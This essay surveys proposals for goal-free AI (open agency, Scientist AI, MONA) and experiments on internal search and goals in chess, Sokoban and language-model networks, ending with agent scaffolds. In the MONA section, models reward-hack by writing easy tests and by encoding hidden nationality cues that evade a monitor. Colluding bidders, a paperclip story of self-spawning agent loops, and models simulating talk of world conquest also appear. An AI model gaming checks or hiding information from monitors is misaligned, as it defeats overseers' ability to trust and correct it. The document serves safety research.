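Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes dividing large projects among many AI systems in what he calls an open agency. The idea follows his earlier proposal for comprehensive AI services, in which many systems would each provide a limited service, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Together they could do what people expect of a general agent, including developing new services, although no single system would pursue a goal of its own across all the services.

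Suppose that a town wants protection from floods. An open agency might work as follows:

1. Officials write a prompt that states the goal, the budget and any other constraints. Several generative models respond with many different plans.
2. Other models criticise and compare the plans. The officials use these assessments to choose one, and they discard the rest.
3. Separate agents carry out the plan in small steps. One orders materials and another schedules the builders, each with its own deadline and spending limit.
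4. Independent monitors check the results, and the officials revise the plan.

The goal is in the prompt, so the officials can change it by writing another prompt. An agent with a goal of its own might resist the change. The plans must also be in a form other components can act on, which usually makes them easier for people to inspect. Critics can reject a plan that comes with a poor explanation. Drexler doesn't think this approach suits every task. A car needs one system that makes fast decisions, whereas building a factory or developing a drug already involves many people with different roles.

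The design separates roles, but it doesn't require weak or specialised systems. Drexler says large and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. This helps answer the objection that the design would be useless, but it makes it harder to guarantee that the systems filling the roles are independent. If copies of one model wrote the flood plans and criticised them, they could share a blind spot about, say, damage downstream. If they also shared a hidden goal, the critic might let through a plan that served that goal.

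Training could also reintroduce a goal. If developers reward the planning models whenever officials accept a plan, the models will learn what persuades officials. A language model without goals may also simulate people who have them. Drexler notes that simulated characters have threatened their perceived enemies and, after prompts about conflict between AI and humanity, talked of world conquest. He suggests that further training could fit such models to their roles, and that the structure of the agency could limit the harm from any remaining misalignment.

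The structure as a whole can still act like an agent. A construction company can pursue a contract for years even if none of its employees cares about flood protection, and the town's open agency could do the same. If the officials prompted it to get the barrier built whatever the residents wanted, the planners might suggest ways to silence the residents without any ill will towards them. Drexler relies on bounded tasks, separate checks and continual human direction to contain this risk. He claims only that these measures would make imperfect alignment methods more effective and failures less catastrophic. He adds that a safe world would also need systems that stop dangerous agents built elsewhere, which may take human coordination that is hard to achieve.

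### A predictor with no stake in its answers

The open agency model does not specify how to train a component that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would be trained to explain and predict the world but not to act in it. One intended use is to help researchers build more advanced AI more safely. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the project.

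LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, traces unwanted goals to two stages of ordinary training in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Language models first learn to imitate human text, which may teach them human drives. Training then rewards answers that people approve of, which may teach the models to flatter or deceive. Scientist AI is meant to avoid both. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a three-stage design with a rule that limits what can influence the training.

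Software rewrites the data so that each source becomes a statement that is true as written. When the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the software records only that the website made this claim in 2025. The system has to work out separately, from all its evidence, whether the Earth really is accelerating upwards.

**Training the predictor.** Given a question *y* and some context *x*, the predictor outputs a probability. Training pushes this towards

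*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*)

which is what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after seeing the fixed dataset *D*. A second component, the Explainer, suggests hypotheses that might account for the data. If someone made a claim, one of the hypotheses must be that the claim is true. This is supposed to teach the predictor to explain what people write instead of copying it.

To keep consequences out of training, developers must never reward or select a version of the predictor because of what happened, or might happen, after people received its answers. For example, they can't choose among saved versions by checking which made the best forecasts once in use. The predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

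**Checking answers before release.** A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a harm that people have specified. It measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. If an answer to a chemistry question would raise that probability from 0.1% to 0.3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

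The ban on consequences matters because an accurate predictor can still steer events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast gives "up" a probability between 25% and 75%, the number goes up with that probability. A predictor could therefore forecast 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10. Every forecast would be correct, and the number would drift to 10 and stay nearby.

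A formal version of the ban, called consequence-invariance, rules this out by making the predictor treat mirror-image situations alike. If it gives "up" a 75% probability at −5, it must give "down" a 75% probability at 5, so it can't push the number upwards from both places. However, it could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The rule's protection in a realistic case depends on how many such symmetries exist, and the paper doesn't analyse this.

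The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far even behind the guardrail:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training score, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a trillion were dangerous in every group and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

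The short proof doesn't show that either number is small. The paper argues separately that they are, because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which few predictors would give by accident and which training doesn't reward. Rarity among random predictors is weak protection by itself, because training is good at finding rare predictors. The argument therefore depends heavily on *C*, which could be large if training rewards a feature that tends to come with danger. An internal planner might be such a feature if planning which thought to think next improves predictions, as Arbital suspects.

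The designers reply that a harmful planner inside the predictor would have to cause a coordinated pattern of wrong answers about safety, which training would penalise, or else show up in the hypotheses that the Explainer states in words. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since a network could hold beliefs it can't express as statements.

Modelling agents is a less serious problem for this design than it seems. A good predictor has to understand fraudsters to predict fraud, but it can estimate how likely someone is to lie without choosing to lie. The danger grows when people ask it what somebody would say and then use the predicted words as output. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that a good enough Scientist AI would retain the information needed to recover an ordinary language model's next-word predictions. That argument answers the worry that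 a Scientist AI would be less capable than a language model, but it also means that someone could rebuild a system that imitates people by asking a long series of honest questions.

The choice of questions can create a goal even more directly. Suppose a company asks the predictor how likely each of 1,000 draft emails is to make a customer renew a subscription, then sends the one with the highest probability. Every estimate may be unbiased, yet the company and the predictor together have selected an email for its effect on the reader. The guardrail would block the email only if it raised the risk of a harm that someone had specified. The designers rely on auditable scaffold code to make such choices visible, but their safety argument covers only goals that arise in the predictor, not misuse or agentic systems built around it.

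The case is still theoretical, and LawZero proposes experiments to test its assumptions. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

### Training on one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take a less drastic approach, keeping a system that acts over several steps but changing how it learns to look ahead. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. They are most concerned about hacks that need several steps, because an early step can damage the checks on a later one.

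In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action to increase the total of all the rewards that follow:

*r*<sub>1</sub> + *γr*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> is the immediate reward, and *γ* sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval, *a*<sub>1</sub>:

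*r*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>

The overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be later, without waiting to see what it leads to. The system can learn a long plan this way, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. An agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

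They tested the method in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model much weaker than those of 2026, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and for code that passed them. Suppose the task is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. Ten tests that all use such triangles are correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them all.

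Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests of this sort. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it had never seen. Training with MONA gave a lower measured reward and much better code. The researchers ran each method ten times and used the same rewards for both. The only difference was that, under MONA, success at writing code couldn't reinforce the earlier choice of tests. The model already programmed well, so the researchers told it at the start to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They think this affected what it learned.

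In the second setting, the model had to rewrite invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision 100% of the time, but having an income higher than expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

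With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, so that the correct decision was to accept, the model described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote a warning about how little money she had left over. The monitor detected almost nothing under either method, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 1. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance. Each method had five runs.

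The monitor seems to have had very little effect. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality openly, but ordinary training still taught it to use hidden hints. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The episode was supposed to end when the camera detected the first block falling in, but the agent could hack the task by blocking the camera's view and then pushing in both. An honest solution of 6 steps would earn 0.94, while a hack of 15 steps would earn 1.85. Agents that optimised over long horizons learned the hack, while the one with MONA pushed in one block. When the researchers added errors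 to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well, but it could avoid the hack even when the errors were large.

A fourth setting gave no clear result because no lasting hack emerged for MONA to prevent. The researchers had expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude in a series of auctions. The bidders briefly tried it, for instance by hiding information in the size of their opening bids, but then settled into ordinary bidding, as they also did under MONA.

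These experiments support the method's central idea, but the two that used a language model had only two steps each. They also show how a goal can return through the training signal. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a separate, fixed model made a decision from each summary. Summaries that led the second model to use nationality earned more approval, so the hidden hints came back. Just checking whether a step worked can therefore bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

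Better forecasts can cause the same problem. If the overseer asks a prediction market how well each summary will do, the traders may spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer then rewards the hint without knowing it exists. Farquhar and colleagues think it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful an action is without seeing what the agent does next. This limits the agent to actions whose value the overseer can understand.

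MONA also doesn't stop a system from cheating within a single step. In the coding task, it could write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. It could also mislead the overseer about how useful an action is, since it still gains from approval. The designers reply that such hacks are easier to detect than multi-step ones, and that developers should make each step small enough to judge and combine MONA with better oversight. Removing the incentive for multi-step hacks doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A model might have picked up a goal before this training started, or find the first half of a hack by luck.

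Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval exactly matches how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the trained system will do at least as well as the expert. But it would be unlikely to learn anything like AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, because top players at first took that move for a blunder, and an overseer who thought the same would have given it low approval. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, both for this reason and because they thought people could still catch and correct most reward hacking.

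## What have experiments found about search and goals in trained systems?

Designers who want a planner or predictor without goals need a way to check what training has produced. Researchers look for search in a trained network's internal calculations and for goals in its behaviour. The most detailed evidence about search comes from networks that play chess and other games, where researchers can tell a good plan from a bad one.

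### What would count as internal search?

Good moves don't show that a network searches, because a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same moves. An investigator would want evidence that:

- the network represents future actions or states, such as where a chess piece will be two moves later
- it represents alternatives and compares them by what they would lead to
- these representations affect what it does.

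A network can meet some of these conditions without the others. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and counts a network as searching only if it compares several complete or partial plans. By these definitions, a network can have a plan without having searched for it.

Probing means training a simple model to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. Intervening means changing some of those activations while the network is running, to see whether its output changes as predicted.

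Researchers need both methods because a probe can find information that the network computes but never uses. A probe might also work out the answer by itself, so researchers often train another probe on a network with random weights and compare the two probes.

### Chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without a search program around it. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the judgments of Stockfish, a very strong conventional chess program. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million online games, producing 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, a short program uses the trained network to rate every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating, without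 examining the opponent's replies.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memory can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. It did less well against other programs:

| Player | Does a program search outside the network? | Rating in a tournament between programs | Puzzles solved |
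|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero with tree search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that normally combines tree search with a neural network. Its policy network rates moves from the current position alone. By the usual formula for chess ratings, Leela with search should score about 96% against its own policy network, so search still makes it much stronger.

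The transformer is an example of amortised optimization, since it learned from answers that another program's search had produced. When several moves were winning, it sometimes switched between different plans and never finished the game, a weakness that a planner would avoid. The researchers dealt with this by using Stockfish to choose among the top five moves in such positions.

These results show that strong play doesn't require a separate search program, though the network's 16 layers might have learned to do something similar to search.

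### Look-ahead inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a process in Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can check which squares matter at each layer. Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one didn't. Each has a single best line of three or more moves, starting with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate.

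If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the follow-up square in the tenth layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

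One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the follow-up square back to the square of the first move. Blocking that connection lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. A probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

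This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several, so they claim look-ahead, not search. They also chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely. The opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, often by capturing a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

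In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for evidence that a chess network compares alternative lines of play. He used 609 puzzles in which the network gave two different lines roughly equal probability. Interfering with the square of one line's first move made the network more likely to choose the other line. Interfering with the square of that line's follow-up move often had the same effect, which suggests that later consequences affect the choice. In longer puzzles, he found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves.

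The network may instead have learned patterns that span several moves. For example, it might recognise a position where a knight sacrifice allows a rook to give checkmate, without generating and scoring candidate moves. Some of Cruz's results fit this explanation. Different attention heads responded to different patterns of squares, and the head that Jenner and colleagues studied mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Cruz accepts that his evidence can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

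### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the look-ahead tests on puzzles the same network gets wrong. They converted the activations at each layer into a choice of move, which shows what the network would play if its later layers added nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output didn't.

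Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, even though the network failed to solve them. A probe could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and blocking the same connection in the attention head still made the correct move less likely. However, the last layers shifted the network's preferences towards cautious play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% of all the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead.

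To test whether caution was responsible, the researchers altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved, so caution had sometimes helped.

The network wasn't trained to make these mistakes. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a tree search, and when the researchers ran that search on the failed puzzles, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them. They suggest that the network learned to prefer safe moves from ordinary games, where this usually helps, and applied the same preference to unusual positions where it doesn't.

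The chess experiments are mainly relevant to whether the network is an optimizer in the sense that requires internal search. They provide strong evidence that it looks ahead and weaker evidence that it compares alternatives. Sandmann and colleagues' result also shows that finding a search inside a network may not be enough to predict its output. An engineer who found the look-ahead and predicted the move it favoured would have been wrong in all 8,648 of these puzzles.

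### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make the level impossible. Researchers have studied a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards. A recurrent network carries activations from one step to the next. Its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with, but it still behaves as if it plans, since it solves more levels when researchers make it wait before moving.

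Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent stood still for five steps, and they seemed to grow from the boxes and the targets at the same time. This resembles bidirectional search, which builds a path from both ends until the two parts meet.

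The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels where the player could walk a short or a long way round, and another 200 where a box could travel by a short or a long route. In each level, they changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step along the long one. How often the network then solved the level by the long route depended on which layer they changed:

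| What the researchers redirected | Success with probe-based changes | Success with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This shows that the network acts on the routes the probes decode. The evidence that it evaluates those routes is less direct, because it is mostly examples in which the arrows first follow a blocked or inefficient route and then change to a better one. A network that kept a single plan and repaired it with rules of thumb could produce the same pictures. The 200 levels of each type were also simple, made by rotating and reflecting 25 handmade designs.

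Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had tested the same type of network on harder levels. Their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed the direction planned for a box, it moved in the new direction 49% of the time. This rose to 82% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success with any of them. The network sometimes walked in circles before pushing a box. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles, so it seems to have learned to use them as extra time to compute.

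Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They found no sign that it held two plans at the same time, and nothing that represented a plan's value. Extra waiting time also wasn't most helpful on the levels where A* has to examine the most positions, as it might be if the network worked like A*.

A later study by some of the same researchers found part of what had been missing. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network stores its plan in grids of activations that match the board. A high number at a square in a "right" grid, for example, means that the network plans to push a box to the right from there. It builds the plan as follows:

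1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative number spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can replace them.
4. When two paths leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

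The researchers demonstrated the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes appeared at first, and then one disappeared. When the researchers removed the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both remained. Erasing what the 59 path-storing grids had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 grids. The researchers also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

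The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself optimizes, and that it acts as an agent. They also conclude that its objective differs slightly from the one used in training. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but a path's strength in the network doesn't depend on its length. The network usually picks short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

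That detail also supports the most sceptical interpretation. If the network usually settles on the first path to connect, it may never compute how good each path would be. Water poured into a maze also tends to reach the exit by the shortest route first, without comparing routes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues reply that the path grids behave somewhat like estimates of value, because positive and negative information from one end of a path spreads to the other and affects which path remains. A definition of search that accepts this as evaluation would include the network, but one that requires an explicit score for each complete plan might not.

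Even with that doubt, this is stronger evidence for an internal optimizer than the chess studies provide, because the researchers found both the competing options and the mechanism that chooses between them. The network also carries out its plans, so the result is also relevant to the agent category, though only within the game. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the network represents anything outside the warehouse.

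### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Rhyming couplets offer a simple way to test whether language models, which produce text one token at a time, prepare for later words. A model could write most of the second line before choosing a word that rhymes, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. They used features, which are patterns of activation that researchers have matched to particular words or ideas. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes an example in which the first line ended with "grab it". The feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed such features and activated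 one for a different word, the second line ended differently. Making the same change at other points in the text had no effect.

The experiment shows that the model represented a future word and that this affected what it wrote, but not that the model compared possible lines. The sound of "grab it" could bring up "rabbit" by association, and the model could then write towards whichever word was most active. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also point out that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompts the researchers examined.

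Attempts to find the same thing in other models have had mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes in total. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and the signal was stronger in larger models. They then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model depended on the information there. In the other models, the probes had found information that the model didn't use at that point.

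*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar difference between two smaller models. In Gemma2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the end of a couplet's first line, when the model needs a rhyme, but not after the second line, when it doesn't. Researchers could steer the model towards a different rhyme at the line break. Llama 3.1 8B has a feature for the same group of words, but it isn't active at the line break, and steering the model there doesn't work. Llama may choose its rhyme later or store the information somewhere else.

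Some language models therefore choose a rhyme in advance, but not all do. This finding is relevant to whether these models are planners, since they can choose the rhyme before they produce the words that lead to it. But detecting an active rhyme provides little evidence about whether a model is an optimizer, which would require evidence that it evaluates alternatives, and even less about whether it is an agent.

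Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are harder to study. They can compare alternatives in those steps, so a study of a single pass through the network could miss most of the search. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that their chess result might carry over, because a language model guides a search over possible chains of reasoning much as Leela's policy network guides a search over moves. They leave open whether learned habits also override correct solutions in mathematical reasoning. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, optimize a goal internally.

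### Do language models use their full ability?

Researchers can also study goals through behaviour. However, a model that fails at a task may be pursuing the goal without the necessary skill, or it may have the skill and not fully use it. Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate these two cases in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* instead measures how well a goal predicts a system's decisions.

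The method first tests a model separately on each skill that a task requires. It then estimates how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compares this estimate with the model's actual performance.

Suppose that a model has to build the tallest tower it can from a set of blocks. Its measurements of the blocks are inaccurate, but it can repeat them as often as it likes. Separate tests show that it can measure blocks, average the results and stack blocks in order. If it used these skills fully, its towers would average 50 centimetres, while blocks chosen at random would give 30. The model measures each block only once, and its towers average 42 centimetres. A simple score would be the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

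(42 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.6

A model that averages numbers badly might be able to build towers only 40 centimetres high. If it built them that high, it would score 1, even though its towers would be lower than the first model's.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks. Most models weren't fully goal-directed, meaning they did worse than their measured skills allowed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that encouraged it to try harder made only a moderate difference.

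A model may score low because it has trouble combining skills. For example, one that can average ten numbers in a separate test might lose track of them while also deciding which block to measure next, and the method would count that as unwillingness to use its skills. Developers have also released much more capable models since early 2025, so the scores may not apply to current systems.

A high score shows that a model works hard at a goal the researchers gave it. This is relevant to the agent category because it suggests that the goal helps explain what the model does. But a high score doesn't show that the model has goals that would persist without the prompt, and that matters most for predicting deception or resistance to shutdown.

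*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes. The researchers compared an agent's actions with the best possible ones and then changed the tasks. The agent coped with changes that left the difficulty the same and with tasks that required it to reach intermediate goals. It did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. A lack of skill alone wouldn't explain the effect of these cues. The researchers also used probes to look for information about the goal before and after the model reasoned. As in the rhyme experiments, finding such information wouldn't by itself show that the model uses it.

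### What a world model does and doesn't prove

Richens, Everitt and Abel's theorem that general agents must have learned a world model offers another way to learn about a system's internals from its behaviour. Their paper *General agents contain world models* (2025), previously titled *General agents need world models*, concludes that the model must be encoded in the agent's activations, because those activations determine its policy.

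The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules stay the same, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent can see the current state in full.
- The agent takes a goal as input and pursues it. For every goal up to a certain complexity, its chance of success must be close to the best possible.

In the proof, an investigator offers the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of its attempts to lift a crate, but the investigator doesn't know this. The investigator gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, by succeeding at most *k* times in ten attempts or by succeeding more than *k* times. The robot must commit to one option with its first action.

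When *k* is 6, the chance of more than six successes is about 65%, so a competent robot chooses that option. When *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is about 62%, so it switches to the other option. The investigator can infer from the switch that the success rate is between about 65% and 74%. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the estimate would usually be much more precise. By repeating this for every action in every state, the investigator could recover an approximate model of the whole environment. An agent that can handle more complex goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

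Real agents rarely meet the assumptions exactly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and sometimes act at random.

The theorem doesn't show that an agent searches its model. An engineer could work out the best action for every goal in every state of a small warehouse and store the answers in a table. A robot that followed the table would meet the theorem's assumptions, and an investigator could recover the success rates from its choices. But the robot would only be looking up entries, because the engineer would have done the search in advance, as Stockfish did for the chess transformer.

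The theorem also can't establish that a system has a goal, because it assumes the agent pursues whatever goal it receives. Finding a world model in another system doesn't imply that the system has a goal either. For example, a weather program contains a detailed model of the atmosphere but doesn't act to bring about any particular weather.

For safety analysis, the theorem is most useful when a system is already known to be a general and capable agent, because engineers then shouldn't assume that it lacks the knowledge to plan. How worrying that knowledge is depends on the environment the agent is competent in. A robot that can handle many goals in a warehouse must have a model of the warehouse, but the theorem doesn't imply that it models the people who can switch it off unless they are also part of that environment.

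## What happens to the categories when a model runs in a loop with tools?

Most of the experiments on search and goals examined a network by itself. Companies often run a language model inside a scaffold, which can turn the model's text into actions such as booking tickets or editing files. Classifying the model may therefore not be enough to classify the product.

### Turning a text predictor into an acting system

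Take the traveller who wanted the cheapest way to reach the airport by nine. A chatbot could recommend the train, but the traveller would have to book it. To make the same model do the booking, a programmer could put it in the same kind of loop that a coding agent uses:

```
context = instructions + request

repeat:
    text   = model(context)
    action = parse(text)
    if action is "finish": stop
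    result  = run(action)
    context = context + text + result
```

The instructions tell the model to output one command at a time from a fixed list. A run might go as follows:

| Pass | Command in the model's output | What the scaffold does | What it adds to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for trains and buses | Queries a timetable | Train, £12, arrives 8.45; bus, £3, arrives 9.20 |
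| 2 | Book the train | Submits the booking | Error: no seats left |
| 3 | Search for taxis | Queries a taxi firm | Taxi, £40, arrives 8.30 |
| 4 | Book the taxi | Submits the booking | Confirmation |
| 5 | Finish | Stops | Nothing |

In every pass the model continues a text, as it does in a chatbot. Ordinary code does the rest, and removing parts of it shows what each contributes. Without `parse` and `run`, the system would only give travel advice. If the scaffold didn't return results, the model's input wouldn't show that the train was full. If the scaffold kept only the latest result, the input to the third pass would include "no seats left" but not the traveller's destination. Without the repetition, the system would look up some trains and stop.

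The third pass looks most like the work of an agent. Nobody told the system what to do if the train was full, but it found another way to get the traveller to the airport on time. Formal tests of agency could still give different results for the model and the loop, because they depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary.

Tallinn warned Karnofsky in 2011 that an outer loop of this kind would be trivial to add, and in this simple case he was right. It is just as easy to add a line before `run` that asks the traveller to approve any payment. The system would then search and plan by itself but couldn't spend money without permission.

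### A loop that the model writes

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story with commentary by the forum writer Veedrac, describes a model that produces the loop itself. A fictional developer has built a very capable text predictor and has good reasons to think it is harmless. The predictor has no goals or memory, one pass through the network allows only about ten seconds' worth of human thought, and it has no information about the computer it is running on.

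The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model outputs a short script that would:

1. ask the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips
2. ask the model, for each idea, for code that carries it out
3. run that code.

The developer reads the script, understands it and doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the developer had run it. The code might crash or place a lot of unwanted orders. In the worst case, one copy of the model infers from its prompt that it is part of a larger, badly coordinated effort and suggests tracking the time left. Later copies rewrite the original script and add a shared database, and the best-organised branch shuts down the others. Only the programs around the model improve during this process.

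In this story, the script supplies the goal by starting every query with the same sentence about paperclips, and the model produces all the ideas for reaching it but retains nothing between calls. Choosing actions for their expected results and taking them requires both, plus a computer that runs their code, so the agent, in the working sense of the word, is the whole system. Veedrac adds that the agent part doesn't have to be clever, since a few badly written scripts are enough if they keep calling a clever model.

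The model still contributed more than text. Veedrac argues that it wrote the script because it took account of what running the script would achieve, although it had no wish to become an agent. On this view, the danger comes from being very good at finding answers that work, and agents are dangerous because using one is so often an answer that works. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend getting another model and supply the prompt. *Tools want to become agents* makes a similar argument about resources. A tool that looks for the best plan within its owner's means will consider the owner's money, energy and influence, and may find that the tool itself is the owner's most effective resource.

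The worst case in the story is hard to reach, because each copy has to write working code after very little thought and improvements have to accumulate faster than errors. But software that calls on other AI systems already exists. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, note that when several agents work together, the "user" who makes a request is commonly another AI agent.

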